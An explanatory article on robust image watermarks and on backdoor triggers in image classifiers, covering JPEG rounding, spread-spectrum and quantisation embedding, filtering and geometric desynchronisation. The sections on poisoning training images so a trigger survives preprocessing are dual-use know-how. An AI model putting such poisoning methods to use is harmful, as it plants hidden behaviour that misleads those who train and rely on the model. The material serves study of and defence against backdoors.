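# Robust image watermarking and backdoor triggers that survive data preprocessing

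## What are a watermark and a backdoor trigger, and what happens to an image before a model sees it?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image, usually to record who owns it or where it came from. A robust watermark is designed to stay readable after processing such as compression, filtering, resizing or cropping. Research on such watermarks began in the early 1990s, at first to protect copyright and more recently also to mark AI-generated images.

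A backdoor trigger is also a pattern placed in images, but it changes the output of a machine-learning model. An attacker adds the pattern to some of the model's training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally on images without the pattern but gives the attacker's label to new images that contain it. Many triggers stop working once ordinary software has compressed or resized the image, but some keep working.

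Watermarking researchers have studied for three decades why some hidden signals survive such handling and others don't. Do the mechanisms they found also explain why some backdoor triggers survive, especially those placed relative to an image's own edges and corners instead of at fixed pixel positions? And in what ways do watermarks and triggers differ?

### Embedder, channel and detector

Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, described watermarking as a pair of mappings. The embedder starts from the cover image $I$, which is the untouched original, and combines it with the watermark $W$ under the control of a key $K$ (in most systems, a number that sets off a random sequence). It returns a marked image $\tilde{I}$:

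$$I \times K \times W \to \tilde{I}$$

Then things happen to the marked image. Borrowing a word from communications, one can call all of them together the channel. What comes out is a distorted image $\tilde{I}'$, and the detector has to work from that:

$$\tilde{I}' \times K \to W$$

The second line does not include the original image $I$, so detection is blind. Kutter and Petitcolas considered this both the hardest version of the problem and the most useful. A blind detector has only the key and the image that comes out of the channel, so it can't use the original to help locate the mark.

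Their list of what the channel may do includes JPEG compression, flipping, rotation, cropping, scaling, blurring, sharpening, changes of contrast and colour, added noise, and printing followed by scanning. They did not distinguish deliberate attacks from routine handling, which seems right, since a crop does the same damage whatever the motive. It does matter whether a distortion changes pixel values, as compression and noise do, or moves the pixels, as geometric distortions such as rotation and cropping do. Moving the pixels can spoil synchronisation, the alignment between where the embedder put the signal and where the detector looks for it.

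*Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) defines a robust watermark as one that nobody can feasibly remove or make useless without also destroying the image. No current method meets this definition. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of distortion and attack, and none withstood all of them. In practice, calling a watermark "robust" means that it survives particular operations at particular strengths.

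### Payload, invisibility, robustness

The payload is the number of bits that a watermark conveys. Kutter and Petitcolas estimated that a useful copyright mark needs about 70 bits, enough for an identifying number like a book's ISBN, plus a year, a set of permissions and a rating. They also described what is still the field's main trade-off: more bits make the watermark less robust, while stronger embedding makes it more robust but also more visible.

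The reason is easiest to see in schemes that divide the image into blocks and give each block one piece of the message. According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), robustness in these schemes depends on the signal behind each piece, which is amplitude multiplied by area, rather than on the number of bits itself. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, each bit gets a block of 4,096 pixels if the message has 64 bits, but only 1,024 if it has 256. At the same amplitude, each bit then has a quarter of the signal. Random noise partly cancels when the detector adds up a block, so the total noise falls only by half, and each bit's signal-to-noise ratio is halved. Doubling the amplitude would restore the ratio but lower image quality.

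The usual measure of the price is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For ordinary 8-bit images it is $10 \log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. A higher value means a smaller change, and doubling the amplitude costs about 6 decibels. (PSNR is convenient more than it is faithful. Kutter and Petitcolas were already warning that it tracks human vision poorly.)

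Neural networks have since loosened part of the trade-off. In the comparison by Abud and colleagues, older methods still damage the image visibly when they carry more bits, while recent learned ones such as PixelSeal, ChunkySeal and InvisMark carry more bits at equal or better image quality. Robustness is increasingly the limiting factor. ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits but is no more robust than PixelSeal, which carries fewer. StegaStamp, the most robust of the methods that mark existing images, alters them considerably more than the others do.

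However, a longer message can also make a watermark easier to detect. To decide only whether an image is marked, the detector counts how many bits match the expected message. An unmarked image should match about half by chance. To keep false alarms below one in 10,000, a 64-bit message needs 48 matching bits, or 75%, while a 256-bit message needs only about 62%. Extra bits therefore help as redundancy until each becomes too faint to read. Consistent with this, Abud and colleagues found that robustness rises with capacity and then stops rising.

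Some watermarks carry no message. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes these as zero-bit watermarks, which indicate only presence or absence. They are the watermarks most similar to a backdoor trigger.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, gave the standard formulation for image classifiers. From a clean image $x$ and a trigger pattern $x_{\text{trigger}}$ the attacker makes a poisoned image by blending:

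$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-\alpha) \otimes x + \alpha \otimes x_{\text{trigger}}$$

Here $\alpha$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel, and $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. If $\alpha$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, the formula pastes an opaque patch onto the image. If $\alpha$ is small everywhere, the formula lays a faint pattern over the whole image. Some triggers don't fit the formula because they warp the image or shift its colours instead.

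Each poisoned image carries the target label, the output that the attacker wants. (A variant called the clean-label attack leaves the labels as they were and poisons only images that already belong to the target class.) The poisoned images then go into the training set among the clean ones, and the person training the model does nothing unusual:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{poisoned}} \cup D_{\text{benign}}} \; \mathcal{L}(C(x;w),\, y)$$

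This is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $w$ until the classifier $C$ makes few errors on the mixed data, as measured by the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The expression has no term for a trigger. The model learns to associate the pattern with the label because the pattern predicts the label very reliably on the poisoned images.

Two numbers describe the result of a backdoor attack. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, which a successful attack leaves roughly unchanged. In one of the 2021 experiments by Li, Zhai and colleagues, the trigger was a small square stamped on the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attack success rate was 100%, but clean accuracy was 91.9%, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason for suspicion.

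In watermarking terms, the attacker is the embedder and the model is a blind detector, meaning it never has the clean original for comparison. Nobody designs the detector; the model learns to detect the trigger during training, from whatever remains of it when the training images reach the model. The channel therefore acts twice, first on the poisoned images before and during training, and again on the test image meant to activate the backdoor.

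### The route of one photograph

Preprocessing, in the broad sense, is every operation on an image between its creation and its entry into a model, and there are many. For example, a photograph might start out 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high.

The camera saves the image as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail by rounding, and the owner uploads it. Social networks tend to process uploads in the same four steps, which *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) lists as format conversion, resizing, enhancement and another round of JPEG compression. *TrueFake* (2025) measured the effect by sharing 60,000 images on each of Facebook, X and Telegram. Telegram recompressed at JPEG quality 85 (the scale runs to 100), and its output had an average PSNR of 37.09 decibels against the upload, with a mean squared error of 15.46. That is a typical change of about four brightness levels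 out of 255. A watermark embedded at 40 decibels has a mean squared error of only 6.5, so the network can easily change the picture more than the watermark did. Facebook varies the quality from image to image and did the most damage of the three.

Ordinary websites also recompress images. WordPress (2016), whose software runs many of them, published a developer's proposal to lower its default JPEG quality from 90 to 82 because this shrank files by about 25% with little visible loss. The default is still 82.

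Next, somebody collects the picture for a training set. One tool for this is img2dataset, which downloads images from lists of web addresses and comes with examples for collections such as LAION-5B and DataComp-1B. By default, according to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI (the Python package index), it fits every image into a square of 256 by 256 pixels, fills the leftover space with a white border, and saves the result as a JPEG at quality 95. The example photograph shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels, with 32 rows of white above and below it. Each pixel in the shrunken photograph replaces about 244 original pixels, and a mark 60 pixels across in the original becomes less than four pixels across.

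Training begins by decoding the file back into pixels, and after that the details depend on the model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns in its documentation that there is no standard way to preprocess an image, and that the right way can differ even between two sets of weights for the same model. Its ResNet-50, a common image classifier, makes a reasonable example. (The published weights come from the ImageNet dataset, which did not pass through img2dataset, but the same code would accept images that did.)

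Training code deliberately varies the images, a process called augmentation. By default, the random-crop function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._geometry* cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image's area, with proportions between 3:4 and 4:3. The flip function mirrors the image left to right with probability one half. The recipe behind the current default weights, published in PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021), resizes the crop to 176 by 176 pixels, adds a randomly chosen distortion, occasionally erases a rectangle, and sometimes merges two training images into one.

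The random crop keeps only about half of the image on average. If it draws a square covering half of a 256-by-256-pixel image, the square is about 181 pixels on a side and can sit in 76 positions along each axis. Only one of the 5,776 possible placements includes the pixel in the bottom right-hand corner.

Preprocessing at test time is not random. In PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the steps are to resize the shorter side to 232 pixels, crop the central 224 by 224, and rescale and normalise the colour values. A new photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, given directly to the model, is resized to 309 by 232 and then loses about 42 columns on each side and four rows at the top and bottom, which leaves about 70% of its area. With the older weights for the same network, the shorter side is resized to 256 pixels instead, and the same crop leaves only about 57%. The choice of weights file can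 therefore determine whether a mark near the edge of a picture reaches the model.

### Where a trigger can drop out

Compressing images for storage can remove a trigger before training starts. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested three inconspicuous triggers with high success rates on uncompressed images. They compressed the data, mostly with a neural-network codec rather than JPEG, and then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 12.5% for FTrojan, which alters an image's frequency content; 44.2% for BppAttack, which coarsens its colours; and 77.6% for WaNet, which warps it slightly. JPEG 2000, a conventional codec, gave nearly the same figures. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so the exact percentages may not carry over to full-size photographs.

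In the same experiments, Li, Chen and Chen also replaced the ResNet-18 with a smaller network, MobileNetV2, while keeping the dataset and compression codec the same. WaNet's success rate fell from 77.6% to 16.7%. Apparently, too little of the warp remained after compression for MobileNetV2 to learn from, although ResNet-18 could, so a trigger's survival can't depend on the image alone.

If a random crop removes the trigger from a poisoned image during training, the image keeps the attacker's label, so the model trains on what amounts to a mislabelled ordinary picture. This weakens the association between the trigger and the label but need not destroy it. The ResNet-50 recipe runs for 600 epochs (passes through the data), so the model trains on hundreds of different crops of the same stored image, some of which contain the trigger. Augmentation may even help the attacker by exposing the model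 to the trigger in many sizes and positions.

Finally, the model may learn the backdoor but then receive a test image in which the trigger has changed. Li, Zhai and colleagues isolated this case in 2021 by training with an intact trigger and moving it only at test time. On images 32 pixels wide, a shift of two or three pixels cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. This kind of failure is the least reassuring for a defender, because the backdoor is still in the weights and a trigger in the right place will still activate it.

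A low success rate alone does not distinguish between these cases, so an experimenter has to vary the processing of the training images and the test images separately.

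## How does a hidden signal survive compression and filtering?

JPEG compression discards information mainly by rounding numbers, and whether a hidden signal survives depends largely on how large it is relative to that rounding. Filtering, which includes blurring and much of what software does when it shrinks an image, weakens some components more than others. Watermarking researchers had developed good defences against both by about 2000, and fairly simple arithmetic explains why these defences work.

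### What JPEG rounds away

Under the JPEG standard, which the standards bodies ISO/IEC (1993) published, an encoder divides each channel of the image (usually one for brightness and two for colour) into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, then turns the 64 pixel values $s_{yx}$ of a block into 64 coefficients $S_{vu}$:

$$S_{vu} = \frac{1}{4} C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

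Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains, and $u$ and $v$ set how quickly that pattern varies across and down. $C_u$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ when $u = 0$, and 1 otherwise; likewise for $C_v$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a typical block has a few large coefficients for slowly varying patterns (low frequencies) and many small ones for fine detail.

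The transform itself loses almost nothing, because its inverse recovers the pixels. The loss comes from quantisation. Each of the 64 coefficients has its own step $Q_{vu}$. In the scheme that ISO/IEC laid down, the encoder divides the coefficient by the step and rounds to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies back:

$$R_{vu} = Q_{vu} \times \mathrm{round}(S_{vu}/Q_{vu})$$

Suppose the quantization step is 16 and the coefficient is 83. Dividing gives 5.19, which rounds to 5, and the decoder returns 80. If a watermark adds 3, the coefficient becomes 86, which divides to 5.38 and still rounds to 5, so the decoded value is the same and the mark is lost. If the watermark adds 6 instead, the coefficient becomes 89, which divides to 5.56 and rounds to 6, and the decoder returns 96. Adding 6 before compression has therefore changed the decoded value by 16. The rounding boundary is at 88, so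 the change needed depends on the original coefficient. If it had been 87, adding 1 would have been enough.

The JPEG standard lets software choose the quantization steps, but ISO/IEC supplied example tables based on measurements of what people can see. *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard*, a textbook chapter, reprints the brightness table, whose first row starts at 16, dips to 10 and rises to 61 for the finest horizontal detail. The first row of the colour table reaches 99 by its fifth entry, so a mark in fine colour detail has to be even larger to survive.

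The quality setting scales these tables. In libjpeg, which many programs use or imitate, quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged. Quality 85, which Telegram used in the tests described earlier, reduces the step of 16 to 5, while quality 10 raises it to 80.

### Why the lowest bits fail

Some early watermarks changed only the least significant bit of each pixel, which determines whether its brightness value is odd or even. This changes the brightness by at most one level out of 255 and gives a PSNR of about 51 decibels, so people can't see the mark.

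JPEG compression almost completely destroys a message hidden in the pixels' least significant bits. Embedding a random message changes about half the pixels by one level, for a mean squared change of 0.5. The DCT preserves total energy, so a typical coefficient moves by only about 0.7, and few coefficients cross a rounding boundary when the step is 16, or even 5. The rounding also shifts the decoded pixels, often by several levels, so whether a pixel ends up odd or even has almost nothing to do with the message.

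Hiding the message in the lowest bits of the DCT coefficients doesn't help it survive compression, because quantisation rounds those bits off. The patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001) makes this objection to several early schemes. Podilchuk and Delp (2001) classed such marks as fragile watermarks, which are still useful because damage to them reveals that somebody has altered the image.

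### Spreading a weak mark over strong components

In the mid-1990s Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon argued that a robust mark has to sit in the perceptually significant components of an image, meaning those whose loss viewers would notice. Three of them explained in a patent that compression and filtering mostly damage components that matter little to a viewer, and that an adversary can remove those components without much harm to the picture. A mark in the significant components is safer because removing it spoils the image.

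The obvious difficulty is that changes to significant components are also the easiest to see. Their solution came from spread-spectrum radio, which distributes a narrow signal over a wide band so that little of its energy falls at any one frequency. They took the DCT of the whole image instead of 8-by-8 blocks, and picked, for instance, the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness. Then they drew a random number $w_i$ for each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If $s_i$ is the original coefficient, the marked one is

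$$x_i = s_i(1 + \alpha w_i)$$

with $\alpha$ set to about 0.1. A coefficient of 830 typically moves by about 83 and a coefficient of 50 by about 5, so the mark is strongest where the image is.

To test for the mark, the detector compares the received coefficients with the originals and works backwards to an estimate $\hat{w}$ of the random numbers. It then computes a similarity score, which is a correlation scaled by the size of the estimate:

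$$\mathrm{sim}(w,\hat{w}) = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot w}{\sqrt{\hat{w} \cdot \hat{w}}}$$

For an image without this particular mark, the score behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

The tests in the patent used one image. The mark remained detectable after JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly damaged the picture, and even at quality 5. It also survived being shrunk to half size and enlarged again, and being printed, photocopied and scanned. After a crop to the central quarter, the detector found the mark only after the experimenters filled in the missing three quarters from the unmarked original.

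That last test is weak evidence of how well detection works in ordinary use. The detector had the original throughout, so this was not blind detection, and the original also helped put the pieces back in place. Without the original, misalignment is a separate and serious problem. The compression results are more impressive, and they are possible because correlation adds up many weak pieces of evidence.

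Take a simplified mark that adds $+a$ or $-a$ to each of $n$ coefficients, following a secret pattern of signs $w_i = \pm 1$. Suppose that processing adds an independent random error $r_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The detector multiplies every observed change by the sign it expects, and sums:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (a w_i + r_i) = na + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

The mark contributes $na$. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

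$$\frac{na}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{n}$$

If the mark is a tenth the size of the error, a single coefficient provides almost no evidence of it. Combining 100 coefficients raises the ratio of mark to error to 1, combining 2,500 raises it to 5, and combining 10,000 raises it to 10.

Quadrupling the number of coefficients therefore lets the embedder halve the mark in each, as the patent notes. The total energy $na^2$ stays the same, so spreading the mark doesn't improve PSNR. It does keep each change small, and an adversary who doesn't know the pattern has no small set of components to target. Hartung and Kutter's *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (1999) compares this redundancy to that of a hologram. A small fraction of the marked data may be enough to recover the mark, though more data makes recovery more reliable.

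The same arithmetic explains how a mark of 3 can survive a rounding step of 16. Large coefficients are spread roughly evenly between rounding boundaries, so adding 3 pushes about 3 in every 16 of them over a boundary, and each of those jumps by 16. The average change after compression is therefore still 3. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of $16/\sqrt{12}$, or about 4.6, so with the original available the detector needs about 60 such coefficients to reach a ratio of 5.

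This works only if the coefficients are large enough to be spread out between the rounding boundaries. In fine detail, most are close to zero. With a step of 16, everything between −8 and 8 becomes zero, so a coefficient of 1 or 2 still becomes zero after gaining 3. If this happens to every coefficient, the average change after compression is zero, and adding up the changes can't recover the mark. I think this is the main practical reason for the "significant components" argument, at least for JPEG.

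High frequencies can also carry a signal that survives compression. *Optimal Differential Energy Watermarking of DCT Encoded Images and Video* (Langelaar and Lagendijk, 2001) hides each bit in a group of 16 to 64 blocks by deleting fine detail from one half of the group and keeping it in the other. The detector checks which half has more high-frequency energy. When choosing what to delete, the embedder counts only the energy that would survive the harshest expected compression. Later compression can't restore the deleted coefficients, so the bit stays readable until compression strips the fine detail from the other half as well. A 512 by 512 image has 4,096 blocks, so it can hold only 64 to 256 bits.

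### Rounding to one of two grids

A blind detector can't subtract the cover image, so the cover's own coefficients count as noise, which is a larger problem than compression. If they vary with a standard deviation of 60, a mark of 3 needs 10,000 coefficients to reach a ratio of 5, compared with about 60 when the original was available.

*Provably robust digital watermarking* (Chen and Wornell, 1999) avoids this interference by encoding the message in the rounding. Its method, quantisation index modulation, uses two interleaved grids of permitted values. The embedder rounds the coefficient to the nearest point on the first grid to embed a 0, or on the second grid to embed a 1.

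For example, the first grid could be the multiples of 32 (64, 96, 128 and so on) and the second the points halfway between them (48, 80, 112). A coefficient of 83 becomes 96 to convey a 0, or 80 to convey a 1. The detector finds the grid point nearest to the value it receives and reads the bit from the grid that point belongs to. It doesn't need the original coefficient, because embedding moves every coefficient onto the grid for its bit.

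Neighbouring points on different grids are 16 apart, so the bit survives any change smaller than 8. JPEG moves a coefficient by at most half a quantization step, so any step below 16 is safe. A step of exactly 16 is also safe here because all the grid points are multiples of 16. A step of 40 is too coarse because it rounds 96 to 80, which changes the bit from 0 to 1. Grids with wider spacing would withstand a step of 40 but would change the image more.

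Chen and Wornell measured robustness by the minimum distance $d_{\min}$ between points that represent different messages. Decoding always succeeds if the disturbance is shorter than $d_{\min}/2$. For spread spectrum, the minimum distance is zero because one cover with a positive mark can produce the same image as another cover with a negative mark. Spread spectrum can therefore make errors very unlikely but can't rule them out.

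To compare the two methods fairly, Chen and Wornell combined several coefficients into one number by projecting them onto a random pattern. Spread spectrum adds a value to that number, while their method rounds it, with the same average damage to the image. If the cover has 1,000 times the power of the channel noise, rounding gives a signal-to-noise ratio 28.8 decibels higher. Spread spectrum would need about 750 times as many coefficients per bit to match that. Rounding's advantage comes entirely from eliminating interference from the cover. If the detector has the original and can subtract it, spread spectrum does better by 1.25 decibels.

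There is a more surprising theoretical result behind this. For covers and noise that follow normal distributions, the largest payload that anyone can convey reliably is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{D}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits per coefficient, where $D$ is the mean squared change from embedding and $\sigma^2$ is the noise power. The cover doesn't appear in the formula. In principle, then, a blind detector can do as well as one that has the original, provided that the embedder takes the cover into account.

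Chen and Wornell's experiments used 512 by 512 images. In one, they embedded 819 bits in low-frequency DCT coefficients, with each bit spread across five blocks, at a PSNR of 36.5 decibels. The detector read every bit correctly after JPEG compression at quality 25. In another, all 512 embedded bits survived added noise that lowered the PSNR from 34.9 to 22.6 decibels.

Their analysis also helps to explain why low-order bits fail. Against disturbances of limited size, replacing the low-order bits of coarsely rounded values was only 2.43 decibels worse than using the two grids. Replacing bits can therefore work fairly well, as long as each bit represents a large enough change.

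The grids are vulnerable to changes in scale, which correlation mostly tolerates. Increasing the contrast by 10% turns 96 into 105.6, which is closer to 112 than to 96, so the detector reads a 1 instead of a 0. The same increase multiplies a spread-spectrum mark by 1.1 and leaves all its signs intact. Quantisation index modulation therefore resists small additive errors very well but, in this basic form, works only if the detector has the scale of the values. A filter that weakens coefficients causes the same problem.

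### Which frequencies survive filtering

A filter multiplies each frequency in the image by some factor. Blurring leaves low frequencies nearly unchanged and suppresses high ones. Shrinking an image removes the highest frequencies, since the smaller image has too few pixels to represent them. When img2dataset shrinks the example photograph from the previous section, the smaller image can represent only about one in 244 of the original's frequency components. For a mark spread evenly over all frequencies, the ratio calculated above would fall by a factor of almost 16, even with perfect realignment. A mark confined to the lowest frequencies could survive nearly intact.

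Filtering can even help detection. Braudaway and Mintzer, at IBM, put most of their watermark's energy into low frequencies and found that blurring the image before detection could improve the chance of finding the mark. The blur removes fine detail in the cover image that would otherwise interfere.

In the 1990s researchers disagreed about where to put a mark. Some followed Cox and colleagues in choosing the strongest components. Others preferred middle frequencies as a compromise, because compression preserves low frequencies and the eye tolerates changes to high ones better. Still others recommended high frequencies, where edges and texture hide changes.

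Su and Girod (2002), in *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking*, turned the dispute into a mathematical problem. They supposed that an adversary knows the average power of the cover and the mark at each frequency, and uses the best linear filter to estimate the mark and subtract it. The estimate is good wherever the mark is strong compared with the cover. If $\Phi_w$ and $\Phi_x$ are the power of the mark and the cover at some frequency, the part of the mark's power that resists estimation there is

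$$\frac{\Phi_w \Phi_x}{\Phi_w + \Phi_x}$$

For a fixed total mark power, the sum of this expression over all frequencies is largest when $\Phi_w$ is proportional to $\Phi_x$. Su and Girod called this the power-spectrum condition. It means that the mark's energy should be spread over frequencies in the same way as the cover's.

Suppose the cover has only two frequencies, with power 1,000 at the low one and 1 at the high one, and the mark has a total power of 2. If the mark's power is split evenly, the adversary can estimate almost none of the low-frequency part but half of the high-frequency part, or about a quarter of the mark overall. If the split is proportional to the cover's power, the adversary can estimate only 0.2% of the mark, because a filter can't separate the mark from the cover at either frequency.

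Su and Girod tested watermarks on a standard photograph of a cameraman, each with a thousandth of the image's power. They filtered each watermarked image until the expected correlation with the watermark fell to zero. The filtered image still looked good when the watermark was confined to middle frequencies or spread evenly over all of them, but it was almost uniformly flat when the watermark's power spectrum had the same shape as the image's.

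The embedding rule of Cox and colleagues comes close to meeting this condition because it changes each chosen coefficient in proportion to its size. That gives their intuition about significant components a firmer basis, but a limited one, because Su and Girod considered only linear filters and a correlation detector that doesn't adapt to the filtering, with perfect synchronisation. Su and Girod's experiments also gave the detector the original image. Without it, a correlator would face the strongest interference from the cover at the frequencies where a matched mark has most of its energy. Their analysis also leaves out how much the detector's score varies from image to image.

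### Hiding strong changes from the eye

Matching the cover's spectrum determines how to divide a mark among frequencies but not how strong the mark can be before people notice it. To estimate that limit, watermark designers borrowed models of vision from image compression. Podilchuk and Delp describe three effects. The eye is more sensitive to some frequencies than others, whatever the image. Its sensitivity to noise also depends on the brightness of the background. Finally, a pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, especially one with the same frequency, orientation and location. Because of this third effect, called contrast masking, a change that would be obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in gravel.

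Together these effects give an estimate of the largest unnoticeable change at each place and frequency, and the embedder can scale the mark to stay just below it. The estimates are imperfect, and Hartung and Kutter advised testing on human viewers. They also warned that zooming in or raising the contrast later can make an invisible mark visible.

Compression relies on the same models of what viewers can see, so a compressor that discarded everything invisible would also discard every invisible watermark. Robust invisible marks are possible partly because real compressors leave some of that invisible detail in place. Podilchuk and Delp point out that JPEG can't take full advantage of local masking because it is limited to one quantisation table for the whole image, which gives the gravel the same rounding steps as the sky. An embedder can calculate the visibility limits separately for each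 block, so it may be able to make changes in the gravel that are larger than the rounding step but still invisible.

In the example brightness table, a change to a coefficient that starts at zero must exceed about 5 to survive at one of the lowest frequencies, but about 30 at the finest horizontal detail. The threshold is higher for fine detail because people are less likely to notice its loss, so compression often removes a mark first where it would be least visible.

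## Why can a small rotation or crop defeat a signal that survives heavy compression?

Rotation, scaling and cropping move the pixels, whereas compression does not. A detector that reads each piece of a hidden signal from a fixed position will then read the wrong pixels, even though the signal is still in the image.

O'Ruanaidh and Pereira (1998), in *A Secure Robust Digital Image Watermark*, hid a message of about 100 bits in a photograph and compressed the file to less than 1% of its original size. The picture looked too poor to sell, but the detector still read the whole message. Yet they warned that this kind of mark cannot tolerate even small errors in where decoding starts.

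### What a one-pixel shift does

Take a pattern of 10,000 random values $w_i$, one per pixel, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. If the image arrives in the right position, and ignoring the cover image for simplicity, every product that the correlation detector adds up is 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i w_i = 10{,}000$$

If the image has moved by one pixel, the detector multiplies each value by its neighbour instead. The two are unrelated, so the products are $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often and mostly cancel:

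$$\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i w_{i+1} \approx \pm 100$$

A misaligned watermark gives the detector a similar result to somebody else's watermark. Making the mark stronger doesn't help, because it still adds only a random sum. For this reason, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* treats geometric distortion as a problem of synchronisation, unlike noise or compression, where signal strength matters most.

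A smooth pattern, by contrast, tolerates small shifts because its neighbouring values are nearly equal. If a sine wave with a period of 32 pixels moves by $d$ pixels in the direction it varies, its correlation with the original is multiplied by $\cos(2\pi d/32)$. A shift of one pixel leaves 98% of the correlation, a shift of four leaves 71%, and a shift of eight leaves none. But because neighbouring values are so similar, the wave has few independent values to carry a message, and smooth shading in the cover image can easily resemble it.

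Rotation is worse than a shift because it moves different pixels by different amounts. Turning a 512 by 512 image by one degree about its centre moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 4.5 pixels. Only the pixels within 29 pixels of the centre, about 1% of the image, move by less than half a pixel. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Watermarking for Images* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2001) cites work from the 1970s on image matching, in which a rotation of 3.5 degrees or a 2% change in scale lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the match from 30 decibels to 3.

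Cropping can do two kinds of damage. *CASIAL* (2026), which presents a neural watermark, separates region removal, where the missing pixels take their share of the signal with them, from desynchronisation, where the signal is present but out of place. Losing a tenth of the random pattern would lower the correlation only to 9,000 if the detector knew where the remaining pixels belonged. But cropping the left side of a picture also moves the point from which the detector counts, and then the correlation falls to about 100. (A displaced backdoor trigger can fail in a similar way, although a trained network isn't a simple correlator.)

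### StirMark

In 1997 Markus Kuhn released *StirMark*, a free program that exposed this weakness in most of the watermarks then on sale, and proposed it as a minimum test for watermarks. The program imitates printing a picture on a good printer and scanning it again. It moves the corners by a small random amount, by default no more than about 2% of the picture's shorter side, and stretches the picture to fit. It then calculates new pixel values and adds an error of at most 1.5 brightness levels. Most viewers wouldn't notice the changes.

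Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, explained why such a test was necessary. Many watermarks survived rotation, resizing or compression separately, but failed when someone combined them. Their study covered six image-marking systems:

- PictureMarc, which came with Adobe Photoshop and Corel Draw
- SysCoP
- SureSign
- EIKONAmark
- JK_PGS, from a Swiss university
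- the spread-spectrum method that Cox and colleagues developed at the electronics company NEC

Moving the corners slightly was alone enough to confuse most systems on the market. A later version of StirMark also bent the picture slightly, most at the centre and hardly at all at the borders, then added a fine random wobble and moderate JPEG compression. Kuhn reported that the program could "more or less reliably" make the marks of every tool he had found unrecognisable.

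In their example for the NEC method, the similarity score fell from 21.08 to 3.74. An unmarked image would score at least 3.74 by chance about once in 11,000 tries, so a trace of the mark probably remained, but too little for the detector to accept. The detector had the original image, as in the compression tests described earlier, but according to Lin and colleagues, the published version didn't line up the two images before comparing them. Later commercial versions added this step.

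SysCoP failed an even simpler test, in which Petitcolas and colleagues deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others, keeping the picture the same size. The software no longer found a valid watermark. Dugelay and Petitcolas, in *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions*, explain the effect with a sequence that loses one value in the middle. The first half is still aligned, but the second half is one place off, so no single shift recovers more than about half of the correlation. Each additional deletion or duplication divides the signal further.

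The full StirMark test also changes pixel values and compresses the image, so a failure on it doesn't by itself prove that geometry was the cause. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira's results help separate these effects, at least for their own watermark. They turned off StirMark's geometric distortions and raised the limit on value changes from 1.5 brightness levels to 128. The picture was badly damaged, but the detector read the message without an error.

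### Searching for the lost position

A detector can undo each plausible transformation in turn and look for the mark each time. If someone has shifted, rotated and rescaled the image, the detector has four unknowns to search over: horizontal offset, vertical offset, angle and scale.

Suppose the detector allows for offsets of up to ±50 pixels horizontally and vertically, rotations of up to ±10 degrees, and scale changes of up to ±10%. For a random pattern in a 512 by 512 image, neighbouring settings should differ by no more than about a pixel at the image's edges. The detector must therefore try 101 × 101 offsets, about 90 angles and about 50 scales, or roughly 46 million combinations.

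Computers can handle that many tries, but each one can produce a false alarm. At the spread-spectrum threshold of 5, one try in 3.5 million gives a false alarm, so a search of 46 million would produce about 13 on average, and the detector would report a watermark in nearly every picture. *A possible solution to the difficult problem of geometrical distortion* therefore treats false alarms, rather than computing time, as the main limit on how many transformations a detector can try.

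Raising the threshold to about 7.7 would solve this problem by bringing the risk for the whole search back to one in 3.5 million. The mark would have to be moderately stronger, by about 50%, to reach that threshold. If the search became ten times larger, the threshold would need to rise by only another 0.3. This is consistent with a theorem in Merhav's *An Information–Theoretic View of Watermark Embedding–Detection and Geometric Attacks* that exhaustive search is asymptotically optimal, which means roughly that no other approach does better when the signal is very long.

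So the false alarms are manageable if a few numbers can describe any distortion the image might have undergone. They are harder to manage when a few numbers aren't enough, as with StirMark's bending.

### Adding a pattern to measure the distortion

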